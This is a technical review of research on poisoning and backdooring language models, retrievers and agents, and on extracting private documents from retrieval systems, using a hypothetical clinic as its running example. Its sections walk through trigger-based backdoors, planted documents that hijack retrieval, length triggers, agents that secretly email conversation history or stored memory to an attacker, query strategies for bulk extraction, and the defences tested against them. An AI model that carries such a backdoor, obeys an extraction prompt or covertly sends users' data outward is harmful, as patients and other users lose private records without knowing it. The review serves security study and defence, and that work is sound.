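Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share of poisoned documents matters. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, and trained each combination of model size and document count three times with different random seeds.

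The backdoor made the models output gibberish, which they measured by perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ))

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability a model assigns to the i-th of n tokens, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. Souly and colleagues counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack was no weaker at the smaller share. Poisoning 0.1% of the 13B model's data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

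Larger models learn more from each example, and this could have hidden any dilution from the extra clean data. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, which brought the total to 72 training runs. The number of poisoned documents still determined the result.

### Whether 250 documents would be enough for copying

The study supports the claim that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs doesn't grow with the training set, and the separate claim that this number is about 250.

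The finding that the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant has broader support than the figure of 250. Souly and colleagues also trained a 6.9B model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. They also planted a jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B during fine-tuning, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. If copying works the same way, a clinic couldn't dilute a backdoor by mixing more clean examples into a poisoned fine-tuning set.

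The figure of 250 documents comes from the gibberish backdoor, and nobody in these studies tried to find the corresponding number for copying. Zhang and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens. Even if their documents averaged 1,000 tokens each, that is 100,000 documents, or 400 times as many. They didn't test smaller amounts, so the copying backdoor could need far fewer.

Souly and colleagues give one reason to expect a low number. They class context extraction with gibberish as a simple behaviour, in which the trigger sharply narrows the range of possible continuations. But any gibberish will do, and a model can produce it without using its input. To copy text, the model has to find the right passage and reproduce it in order, and the correct output is different each time. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours.

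The result also does not show that such a backdoor would reach users. The main experiments measured models during and after pretraining, and according to an appendix, the pretraining backdoors did not persist through post-training. That test used fairly small models and supervised fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues describe persistence through realistic post-training as an open question. The gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues did persist, possibly because they wrote their poison as chats, which resemble post-training data more closely than the text fragments in the later study.

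Further clean pretraining also weakened the language-switching backdoor, though slowly. Versions planted with different mixtures of clean and poisoned batches all started with a success rate near 100% but decayed at different speeds, so the success rate straight after poisoning is a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

### Persistence through the training of an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put poisoned models through a longer pipeline. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, again poisoning 0.1% of the data. They then turned each model into an agent that writes commands for a computer's command line. They used supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for solving command-line tasks correctly.

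The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string, which the attacker would have to place in text the agent reads. The other was a kind of file path that could appear naturally on a target's computer.

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations are sample conversations in which the assistant responds to the trigger with the command, much like the poisoned chats of Zhang and colleagues. Declarations are ordinary-looking documents that state the link between trigger and command as if it were a fact. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which the models trained on declarations issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three seeds:

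| Model and trigger | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, file path | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| 4B, file path | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| 1.7B, rare string | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| 4B, rare string | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

The backdoor succeeded more often after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data was clean, and the two later stages changed little. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model can't yet follow the test's conversation format, so it can't act on what it has learned. Testing a model before post-training can therefore make a backdoor look weaker than it is.

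The final rate varied widely across seeds. For the 1.7B model with the file-path trigger, it ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so an attacker could not predict the outcome of a single training run.

Allowing 32 attempts also matters. On a single attempt, the final 4B model issued the command 50.9% of the time with the file path, but only 1.8% of the time with the rare string. If that 1.8% chance had been the same for every prompt, roughly 40% would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts, and resending a failed query would often not help an attacker.

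Demonstrations did much worse. In the 4B model, their final rate was 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a response pattern but leave a stated "fact" intact for the model to use later. They don't test this explanation directly.

This seems to conflict with the copying backdoor, which survived even though Zhang and colleagues planted it with demonstrations. Some of the difference comes from the scoring, since a model gets partial credit for repeating part of a prompt but none for producing part of a command. Hu and colleagues also did more extensive post-training, and half of their main fine-tuning data taught the agent what to do in the kind of situation where the backdoor should act. It is hard to say whether a copying backdoor would have survived the same training.

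At lower poisoning rates, the rare-string backdoor nearly vanished. In single runs of the 4B model with declarations, the final rate fell from 20.0% at 0.1% poison to 0.8% at 0.01%, and it was 1.4% at 0.0005%. With about 1,000 test prompts, the last two figures correspond to about 8 and 14 prompts, so the apparent increase means little. The lowest poisoning rate was equivalent to 2,500 documents, ten times the number Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. Planting a behaviour that survives post-training can evidently take far more poison than planting one that appears during pretraining.

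### From the user's message to retrieved documents

None of these experiments included a retrieval database. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the model repeated an instruction from the user's own message. They present the attack as a way to steal private prompts, but stealing a prompt would require the model to repeat text that someone else put in the context.

In the notation for a RAG system, the poisoned chats trained the model to output q when given q ⊕ t. An attacker on the clinic's system wants it to output D when given s ⊕ D ⊕ q ⊕ t. Whether the model would do this may depend on the clinic's template. If the software pastes the retrieved documents into the user's turn, a model that repeats that turn would copy them too. If the documents are in the system prompt or a separate section, the model might return only the attacker's question.

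Length is another difference. Before post-training, the poisoned 7B model could reproduce a 50-token prompt exactly, but three retrieved documents can easily total several hundred tokens. The fine-tuning experiments show that small models can copy that much when the poisoned examples contain documents. They don't show that a model poisoned to repeat short instructions would copy text that long, or that it would still do so after post-training.

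The agent study doesn't fill this gap either, because its backdoor always produces essentially the same command. Hu and colleagues say it is still unknown whether behaviours that can't be reduced to a memorised string would be as durable, and copying unseen documents is such a behaviour. Their October 2026 survey of earlier pretraining attacks mentions no test with retrieved documents, but the survey is short, so such a test may exist.

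A direct test would put stand-in documents into the poisoned chats, run the model through full post-training, and then connect it to a database it had never seen. It would also need to vary the number of poisoned documents and where the documents appear in the context. The shared-run method of Bordt and Pawelczyk could greatly reduce the compute needed for pretraining.

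## Experiments on retrieval and how much of a database can be reached

A triggered query can leak only the documents that the retriever fetches for it. If the clinic's database holds 10,000 documents and the retriever returns three, a perfect leak exposes 0.03% of them. The total an attacker could take also depends on how many queries they can send and how often the retriever returns new documents, so a high success rate per query doesn't measure it.

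### A simple model of coverage

Suppose each query fetches k documents at random from a database of N, with every document equally likely. A given document escapes one query with probability 1 − k/N, and it escapes m independent queries with probability (1 − k/N)^m. The expected number of distinct documents fetched is therefore

N(1 − (1 − k/N)^m)

For N = 10,000 and k = 3, this comes to about 2,600 distinct documents after 1,000 queries and 9,500 after 10,000. Growth slows because later queries fetch more repeats. About 400 of the 3,000 documents fetched by the first 1,000 queries are repeats, compared with more than 20,000 of the 30,000 fetched by 10,000 queries.

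If an attacker sends m queries that each retrieve k of the database's N documents, the share of the database reached depends almost entirely on mk/N, the average number of times each document is retrieved. Retrieving every document takes at least N/k queries. Sending exactly that many reaches about 63% of the database, whatever its size, and sending three times as many reaches about 95%.

Turning the formula around gives the number of queries needed to reach a share c:

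m ≈ −(N/k) ln(1 − c)

Reaching half of the clinic's database would take about 2,310 queries, or 46 days for one account limited to 50 queries a day. The same account would need more than 12 years to reach half of a database of a million documents. But 1,000 queries would expose almost 3,000 documents from the larger database, slightly more than from the smaller one, because fewer of the retrieved documents would be repeats.

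### Why real retrieval behaves differently

Retrievers don't pick documents at random. A general note about blood pressure may be close to many queries, while an oddly worded letter may be close to almost none. Let pᵢ be the probability that one of the attacker's queries fetches document i. These probabilities add up to k, and the expected number of distinct documents becomes

Σᵢ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^m)

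Each term grows more slowly as pᵢ rises, so the sum is largest when all the probabilities are equal. The simple formula is therefore an upper limit for an attacker who sends independent queries and doesn't learn from the answers.

Uneven retrieval can greatly reduce the number of documents that queries reach. If 2,000 of the clinic's 10,000 documents take up 90% of the places in the results, 1,000 queries reach about 1,800 documents, compared with 2,600 with even retrieval. With 10,000 queries, the total is about 4,500 instead of 9,500. Most of the remaining documents come up so rarely that sending more queries is an inefficient way to find them.

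An attacker who reads each answer before writing the next query can do better, and could in principle exceed the simple formula. The limit is km documents or the whole database, whichever is smaller.

Attackers also may not want the whole database. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines the attacker's aim as extracting a target set of documents, with a penalty for leaking irrelevant ones. Someone who wants one patient's records can put the patient's name in the query, and may need only a few attempts. Coverage measures the risk of bulk theft, so low coverage doesn't mean that a particular patient's records are safe.

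### What attackers recovered from unmodified models

Experiments on models without a backdoor serve as a control by showing how much an attacker can recover through prompt injection alone. The early experiments of Zeng and colleagues are too limited to establish this, because their 250 prompts could fetch at most 500 documents and the researchers counted leaks, not the share of the database recovered.

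Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, first measured how accurately models copy retrieved text. They built a database from 1,165 Wikipedia articles too recent for the models to have seen in training. They sent 230 older, mostly unrelated questions, each with an instruction to repeat the retrieved text. Average ROUGE-L, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 46 for SOLAR-10.7B to 99 for Qwen1.5-72B. Among the Llama 2 chat models, it rose with size, from 80 at 7B to 90 at 70B. Instruction-tuned models scored about 66 points higher than their base versions, which fits the idea that the attack exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions.

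The same study gives some evidence that models copy familiar text more accurately. When Qi and colleagues replaced the articles with the Harry Potter novels, which the models had probably seen in training, ROUGE-L rose by 12 points for the 7B Llama model and by 6 points for the 70B one. However, the questions in that test were also more relevant to the text, so familiarity may explain only part of the rise. Still, experiments that use public documents could somewhat overstate how accurately a small model would copy a clinic's private files.

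In March 2024, they attacked 25 customised versions of ChatGPT from OpenAI's GPT store. All 25 leaked text from their uploaded files, 17 on the first query and eight on the second. The average query extracted about 750 words.

Qi and colleagues also tested how much of two collections they could reconstruct with 100 queries each:

| Collection | Total words | Words recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
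| First Harry Potter novel | 77,000 | about 32,000 | 41.7% |
| Recent Wikipedia articles | 1,569,000 | about 50,000 | 3.2% |

The share was 13 times lower for the larger collection, but the amount of text was about 57% greater. The conditions also favoured the novel, because the questions covered each chapter and the model may have known the book already. If each query had returned 750 random words of the Wikipedia collection, the simple formula would predict a share of 4.7%. The actual share was about two thirds of that.

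### A stronger attack on commercial models

He and colleagues tested six attacks on databases of 1,000 documents, with ten documents fetched per query. At least 100 queries are therefore necessary to recover everything, and the researchers allowed up to 300. They tested each model with and without a line in the system prompt telling it not to disclose retrieved text. The table shows the percentage of a database of medical dialogues that three of the attacks recovered after 300 queries:

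| Attack | Defensive instruction | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | no | 11.1 | 5.5 | 18.2 | 19.3 |
| Qi and colleagues | yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Zeng and colleagues | no | 7.6 | 23.5 | 23.1 | 23.6 |
| Zeng and colleagues | yes | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| He and colleagues | no | 36.5 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 48.7 |
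| He and colleagues | yes | 34.0 | 48.1 | 45.7 | 49.4 |

The defensive instruction stopped the two older attacks almost completely on the three commercial models, but it barely affected the newer one. The newer attack first uses a language model to search for a request that the target will follow. Against Gemini, this search took fewer than 16 queries on average. When He and colleagues ran the attack on the same models without a database, it recovered nothing, so the leaked text must have come from retrieval.

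The paper states that Claude refused nearly all the earlier attacks even without the defensive instruction, but its table shows refusal rates of between 0% and 45% in that setting, and rates close to 100% only with the instruction. The earlier attacks recovered little from Claude in either setting. Claude never refused one of them, and that attack still recovered nothing, so a model can answer an extraction request without reproducing the documents. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

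Without the defensive instruction, the newer attack met no refusals, which makes it a good test of retrieval. The simple formula, which assumes random retrieval, predicts 63% coverage after 100 queries and 95% after 300. The attack reached roughly half that, with 26% to 30% after 100 queries and 37% to 49% after 300. Each query fetched ten documents, but the first 100 queries recovered about three new ones each, and the next 200 recovered one or fewer each.

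The attack reached this much of the database by adapting its queries. It sends passages of unrelated text until it finds a new document, then looks for neighbouring documents with queries that mix that document's content with other material. He and colleagues compared the complete method with unrelated passages alone, using GPT-4o mini. After 300 queries, the passages alone had recovered 32.5% of the database and the complete method 54.2%. However, the complete method scored only 45.7% and 48.3% on the same model in the main tests, so part of the difference may be noise.

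He and colleagues found that choosing queries as far as possible from everything already recovered worked worse than using random text. A space with hundreds of dimensions has many directions that lead away from the known documents, and most lead to regions with no documents. The retriever then returns whatever is nearest, which is often something the attacker already has.

*SNAPRAG* (2026) describes a later attack that needs fewer resources to search because it generates its queries without calling a language model. The attack also chooses how different each query should be from what it has already found. The paper claims an extraction rate 7.7% to 19.9% higher than the strongest competitor's when the number of queries is limited. Moderation reduced the leaks but did not stop them.

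An attack can have a high "extraction success rate" and still recover little of the database. In *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report rates of 77% to 96% for correctly identifying private sentences in the answers. They sent 30 queries to each database and fetched three documents per query, so they could have reached at most 90 documents in each. One of their source collections contains more than 100,000 dialogues.

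Their attack addresses the problem that an ordinary answer mixes retrieved facts with the model's general knowledge. It sends the same question to the RAG system and to a model without retrieval, then scores each sentence of the RAG answer by its closest match in the other answer:

Sᵢ = max_j cos(vᵢ, uⱼ)

Here vᵢ and uⱼ are the vectors for sentences in the two answers. A low score suggests the sentence came from the database. A second model adjusts the score if the two sentences contradict or imply each other, and a small classifier makes the final decision.

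Chen, Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on sentences they had labelled by comparing them with the retrieved documents, which an outside attacker can't see. An attacker could train on a stand-in system instead, but the results might be worse. A copying backdoor would make most of this work unnecessary.

### How the operator's settings change the leak

Reducing k slows bulk extraction. When He and colleagues varied k from 5 to 20, about 30% of the database leaked each time, provided that the attacker sent N/k queries, which meant 200 queries at k = 5 and 50 at k = 20. This matches the simple model, in which coverage depends on mk/N, although the measured coverage was about half what the model predicts. A lower k also makes the system's answers less complete.

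Smaller chunks have a similar effect. Cutting every chunk in half doubles N, so the same number of fetched chunks covers half as much of the database. The model may also copy smaller chunks less completely. Qi and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and recovered more text from one chunk of 4,096 tokens than from eight chunks of 512, although the total length was the same. Chunks that ended with a complete sentence leaked more, because when a chunk ended mid-sentence, the models tended to generate a made-up continuation instead of moving on to the next chunk.

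A limit on answer length can matter more than k. If the clinic's assistant stops after 500 tokens and its chunks average 200 tokens, each answer can contain only two complete chunks, even if the retriever fetches ten. The attacker then has to send more queries or move the unread documents to the top of the results. A limit this tight would also cut off some legitimate answers.

### What a backdoor adds

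With a backdoored generator, the attacker no longer has to persuade the model to reproduce its context and only has to bring up new documents. If a query makes the model copy all the fetched documents with probability a, and nothing otherwise, the expected coverage becomes approximately

N(1 − (1 − ak/N)^m)

Peng and colleagues measured an average success rate of 94% for the backdoor on Gemma, while extraction prompts rarely got above 1%. With the clinic's 10,000 documents, 1,000 queries would recover about 2,500 documents at a 94% success rate and 30 at 1%. Both estimates are probably somewhat too high, because the study also counted partial leaks as successes.

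A backdoor's advantage is much smaller if the attacker can find a prompt that works. The newer attack by He and colleagues was refused on at most 8% of queries, even with the defensive instruction, so a backdoor could raise *a* only slightly, and the retriever would still return the same documents repeatedly. The backdoor would still offer certainty, since an operator can change the system prompt or switch to a model that refuses more often, and the prompt attacker would then have to start again.

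A backdoor may also help with retrieval. He and colleagues point out that long jailbreak text can interfere with the part of a query meant to retrieve new documents, whereas a one-word trigger leaves almost the whole query free to steer retrieval.

Success rates per query don't show how these effects combine over a long series of queries. The most useful missing experiment would connect a backdoored generator and a clean version of it to the same database, let an attacker send each the same number of queries, and count the distinct documents recovered from each.

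### Planted documents that wait for a word

An attacker can also get trigger-dependent behaviour without retraining any model. *Phantom* does this with a single document planted in the database. The attacker needs a way to add that document, such as emailing someone whose assistant indexes their mailbox.

One part of the document controls retrieval. With x for the planted document, t for the trigger word and q₁, …, qₙ for a set of ordinary queries, the attacker adjusts the text to make this loss as low as possible:

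L = (1/n) Σⱼ [sim(x, qⱼ) − sim(x, qⱼ ⊕ t)]

The loss is low when the document is far from ordinary queries but close to the same queries with the word added. When the document just repeated the word many times, the retriever never returned it. The remaining text contains an instruction for the generator and, if necessary, a string designed to overcome its safety training. In the basic version, the attacker computes these adjustments with direct access to both models.

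The main tests used 25 queries per trigger, repeated with three random seeds, on a collection of more than eight million passages. The triggers were names of brands and celebrities, which people often include in ordinary questions. The single planted document missed the top five results for at most 10.7% of queries containing the trigger.

Disclosure was less consistent. The paper measures how closely the output matches the retrieved text by edit distance, longest matching passage and similarity of meaning, but doesn't give a success rate. The Vicuna models copied large parts of the context unchanged, while Llama 3 and Gemma were much more resistant.

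In another test, the planted document told Llama-3-8B to email the retrieved text to an outside address. The model used the email tool correctly on 54.7% of queries, and on 64.0% with the extra string. The difference is only seven of 75 attempts, so the string's benefit is uncertain. The researchers counted correct uses of the tool, not how much of the text each email contained. With email, the attacker no longer has to be the person asking the question.

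*Phantom* also demonstrates the attack on Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA application that lets people query files on their own computers. The researchers did not know how its retriever worked and used a different one to prepare the document they planted. They loaded the Enron emails and this document into the application. When they asked a question containing the trigger, the application printed its entire context, including emails. This shows that the attack can work on a real product, but it is little evidence of how often the attack would succeed.

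The planted document takes up one of the k places in the results. With k = 5, at most four private documents can leak per query, and with the clinic's k = 3, at most two. A backdoored generator is therefore somewhat more efficient for bulk extraction. With *Phantom*, however, the attacker can target a system whose models all came from honest suppliers.

### Retrievers with a backdoor

The retriever is a trained model too, and operators often download one. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) trained retrievers to react to grammatical errors. Errors were added to some of the training questions and their correct passages, so the retriever learned to match faulty text with faulty text. Planted passages with similar errors then came up when a user made a mistake, but almost never for correct queries. The attack needs access to both the training data and the database. The planted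 passages made up 0.048% of a collection of 21 million, or about 10,000 passages, compared with one document for *Phantom*. The aim was to spread unwanted content such as spam, and the passages didn't instruct a generator to leak anything.

In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) removed the need for planted passages by supplying a backdoored retriever to a search agent, a language model that can send several queries before it answers. They poisoned about 9% of the retriever's training examples and left the agent and the documents unchanged.

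In one attack, the trigger made the retriever return irrelevant passages. Xu and colleagues tested two retrievers on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets and scored the answers with F1, which measures the overlap between an answer and the correct one. The trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. On questions without the trigger, the backdoor changed F1 by less than two points. One of the triggers was a common English word, and F1 fell by 14 to 35 points on 90 unaltered questions that contained it.

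Another attack made the retriever return one chosen document that was already in the collection. For 99.8% to 100% of triggered questions, that document was among the top three results in every round of the search, even though the agent kept changing its queries. Without the trigger, the document appeared for fewer than 3% of questions.

Xu and colleagues measured damage to answers and control over retrieval, but did not test for leaks. A backdoored retriever determines which documents reach the context, but a generator without a backdoor would still write an ordinary answer from them. To leak the text, the attacker would also need a backdoored generator or a successful extraction prompt.

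Combining a backdoored retriever with a backdoored generator could be worse than backdooring the generator alone. A retriever that returned a different set of documents for each triggered query could avoid most of the repeats that slow down bulk extraction. Xu and colleagues did not train a retriever to do this, and one that always returned the same document would have the opposite effect. Their method also uses the attacker's knowledge of the collection to choose which documents to promote. They give public scientific papers as an example of a collection an attacker could obtain, but an attacker could not get a clinic's private files the same way.

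Another attack used a trigger to make the agent search for longer, raising the number of search rounds by 78–88% at its strongest setting. If the generator also copied everything in its context, each query might expose more documents.

### One database, many users

Copying causes a breach when the user isn't entitled to read the retrieved documents. If each of the clinic's patients had a separate database, a copying backdoor would show patients their own records, which would be a malfunction but wouldn't disclose anything to another patient. In a shared database with no permission check, a patient's question about a blood thinner may retrieve letters about other people taking the same drug, and a copying backdoor would reveal those letters in full. He and colleagues cite a warning from the European Data Protection Supervisor that unauthorised users may obtain confidential information from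 RAG systems connected to sensitive files.

Sharing also spreads the damage over many people. Suppose the clinic's 10,000 documents belong to 500 patients, with 20 each. Under the simple model, 100 triggered queries reach about 3% of the documents but expose at least one document for about 45% of the patients. After 1,000 queries, the attacker has about a quarter of the documents and at least one for nearly every patient. Uneven retrieval would lower these figures, but the share of patients affected would usually remain well above the share of documents reached.

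The operator can prevent this by checking permissions before the documents enter the context. Even if the check works correctly, accounts with broad access remain a risk. A receptionist who can read every patient's file could use the trigger to copy them in bulk, and so could anyone who stole the receptionist's password.

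## Experiments on agents that leak system prompts and stored memory

A permission check on a clinic's database limits what the person asking can see, but it doesn't protect those documents if the model can send them to someone else. A patient could ask an ordinary question about their own file, get an ordinary answer, and never learn that the model also sent the file to an outside server.

A model can do this once an operator connects it to tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a store of notes about the user. A model that uses tools is called an agent. To use a tool, the agent writes a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and supplies its inputs. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the model's context.

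An agent can fetch private text with one tool call and send it out with another, so the attacker doesn't have to read the agent's answer. If the trigger is a condition that ordinary use will eventually meet, the attacker doesn't have to send a query either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) similarly contrasts a chat-only model, which can normally disclose information only in its output, with an agent, which can choose an outside destination and act on the user's behalf.

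### Input length as a trigger

Wen and colleagues built MetaBackdoor, a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than its wording. The text can be ordinary, so a filter that checks for unusual words can't detect the trigger.

Length is available to the model because transformers need information about word order. Their central operation, attention, compares tokens with one another, but on its own it can't distinguish "the nurse called the patient" from "the patient called the nurse". Developers therefore add position information. In rotary position embedding, a widely used method, the attention score between tokens at positions m and n has the form

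uᵀ R(m − n) v

where u and v are vectors for the two tokens and R is a rotation that depends only on the distance between them. In an input of L tokens, the last token is L − 1 positions from the first. Long inputs therefore contain distances that short ones don't, and training can attach a behaviour to them.

To check this explanation, Wen and colleagues used a version of Gemma-3-4B that they had trained to give one fixed topic label to any news text of 90 tokens or more. On texts of 30 to 60 tokens, the model gave that label 24.2% of the time, about what one would expect with four topics. Adding 40 or 80 to every position number didn't change the rate. Without any change to the words, doubling the distances between position numbers raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. With tripled distances, a 30-token text spans 87 positions and a 60-token text spans 177, so nearly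 all the texts reached the trigger region.

The trigger can take three forms:

- threshold: L ≥ τ
- band: τ₁ ≤ L ≤ τ₂
- exact: L = τ

A length threshold suits an attack that should start by itself once a conversation gets long. An exact length suits an attacker who writes the query and can count its tokens, while a range of lengths allows some error. On news classification, all three triggers had success rates above 96% on four small open-weight models.

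Ordinary training data can contradict a length trigger, because some clean examples will happen to have a length that matches the trigger. When the researchers added 100 such examples with correct labels, the success rate was 94.9% for the threshold, 86.7% for the band and 78.1% for the exact length.

The attack's most quoted figure, 90 poisoned examples, also comes from classification. With that many, the attack succeeded 91.43% of the time on average, with a spread of 8.49 points. The experiment doesn't show how many examples it would take to make a model copy private text, which is harder than classification. A classifier only has to choose one of a few labels, and a clean model already picks the attacker's label about a quarter of the time. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* nonetheless applies the figure to the attack in general, including the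 theft of system prompts.

### Leaking system prompts

For the leakage attack, each poisoned example paired a system prompt with a query longer than a set threshold, and the target answer was a short opening phrase followed by the system prompt. In RAG notation, the model learns to output s instead of D. Wen and colleagues tested the attack with realistic system prompts that were not in the training data, and counted a leak only if the answer contained the exact prompt.

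The threshold was 64 tokens. The model leaked the prompt in 15% of trials at 60 tokens, 55% at 63, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. Whenever it produced the opening phrase, the prompt that followed was correct. The leak rates are all multiples of five, which suggests only about 20 trials per length, but the rise is too large to be chance.

The researchers also used random strings of letters and numbers as system prompts, after checking that the strings did not appear online. The model copied these less reliably than normal prompts, but still at a high rate once the input was long enough. This is good evidence that the model copied from the context, since it could not have memorised or guessed the strings. It also partly addresses the concern that the fine-tuning experiments on retrieved documents used familiar public text.

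The model leaked in more than half of trials at 63 tokens, when it should not have leaked at all, so the length threshold is not sharp. An attacker who wants to keep the backdoor hidden would need to set the threshold well above the length of normal inputs.

That would be difficult in a RAG system. The retrieved documents alone would usually exceed 64 tokens, so a threshold that low would probably activate the backdoor on almost every query, and the clinic would notice. The supplier would have to choose a higher threshold without knowing how long the clinic's chunks are or how many the retriever returns.

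### A conversation that grows into the trigger

In a chat, the context gets longer with each turn, so a threshold trigger can activate without anyone meaning to activate it. Wen and colleagues trained a model to write a tool call, once the conversation was long enough, that would email the conversation history to the attacker. They then simulated a user having normal conversations with it:

| Conversation length | Trials | Produced the tool call | Included the right history |
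|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The 75% figure comes from 24 successes in only 32 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. The dependence on length is much more certain than the exact rate.

A trial counted as a leak if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation. Thirty tokens is about 4% of a 700-token conversation, so the test shows that the model often started copying the conversation, but not how much of it an attacker would receive. The researchers also assessed the call the model wrote, without assuming that software would always run it. They describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems right.

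If the clinic's software keeps retrieved documents in the conversation history, a complete copy of the history would include them. The experiment did not test this.

### Three defences and clean retraining

Wen and colleagues tested three existing defences on the classification backdoor with the 90-token threshold. The results may not apply to the leakage backdoors, whose outputs are quite different.

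ONION deletes words that make a text unusually hard to predict. At its most aggressive setting, it lowered the success rate from 100% to 90.5% because it shortened the average input from 100 tokens to 89.9, which put some inputs below the threshold. BAIT looks for an output that a model is unusually likely to produce. It flagged neither the backdoored models nor the clean ones.

STRIP mixes an input with other texts and checks whether the answers still vary. If they hardly change, a trigger may be controlling them. The added text was about 60 tokens long, so the test worked only when it pushed the input well past the threshold:

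| Original input length | Variation (entropy), clean model | Variation (entropy), backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 34 tokens | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 45 to 54 tokens | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 65 to 70 tokens | 0.79 | 0.01 |

None of these inputs would have activated the backdoor before STRIP lengthened them. The low values therefore show that the model is backdoored, but they don't identify a triggered query. An operator who suspected a length trigger could test for it more directly by asking the same question at many lengths and looking for a sudden change. This should find a threshold quite easily, though coarse steps could miss a narrow band or an exact length.

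The researchers also took the model that leaked system prompts and fine-tuned it on clean news classification. About 40% of triggered inputs still caused a leak. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so the backdoor could not be detected from this drop in accuracy.

By contrast, the 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports almost no decline after clean fine-tuning for BadAgent, one of the earliest backdoors for agents. A length trigger may be easier to erase than a rare-word trigger because clean data often contains long inputs with normal answers, which train the model directly against the backdoor. If so, clean fine-tuning on long conversations would remove more of the backdoor than fine-tuning on short news texts. The single retraining test can't confirm this.

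### An agent that sends out stored memory

Many agents keep session memory, a store of facts about the user and earlier conversations. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* presents Back-Reveal, a backdoor that makes a fine-tuned agent read this memory and send its contents to the attacker in a request that looks like ordinary retrieval. The trigger is one to five subject words that occur together in a user's question, and someone interested in the subject will use such words naturally.

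The experiments covered three subjects, which were livestreaming, care for people with Alzheimer's disease, and courses on AI. The researchers sent 1,000 triggered queries for each combination of model, subject and trigger length. They measured false activations on 5,000 general questions. The ranges in the table cover the three subjects:

| Model | Activation, one word | Activation, five words | False activation, one word | False activation, five words |
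|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3–94.7% | 97.9–98.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 95.2–95.5% | 98.3–98.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.2–96.6% | 98.7–98.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell by less than 1%. Activation rose slightly with model size, but three models from different families are too few to establish a trend.

An activation counted if the agent read its memory and then contacted the attacker's server, even if it didn't send the memory completely or accurately. The false activation rates come from general questions, whereas people who download a model for caregivers will mostly ask about caregiving. The test doesn't measure how often such questions would set off the backdoor when they don't contain the trigger words.

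The attack used 125,000 triggered examples per subject. The researchers did not look for the minimum needed, and other attacks have needed less poisoned data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that poisoning as little as 2% of the data caused leaks of confidential information with over 80% success.

The attacker's server also sends back replies, which can lead the agent to ask the user for more personal details. For a fully cooperative user, *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* estimates a loss of about 7.8 out of ten profile fields over five turns. This is a calculation from success rates on single steps. With p for the chance that a turn succeeds, the published formula is

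E ≈ min(2 Σₜ pᵗ, 10)

This formula counts the two fields from turn t only if every turn up to t succeeded. The paper's measured rates put p between 0.79 and 0.86, which gives 5.2 to 6.5 fields, not the published 7.8. Counting each turn separately gives 10p, or 7.9 at the lower rate, so the published figure probably came from that method. Either way, the estimate is an upper bound, as the paper acknowledges, because real users change the subject or refuse to answer.

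Session memory holds facts about only one user. A backdoored agent that could also search the clinic's retrieval database might leak far more, but none of these experiments gave an agent that access.

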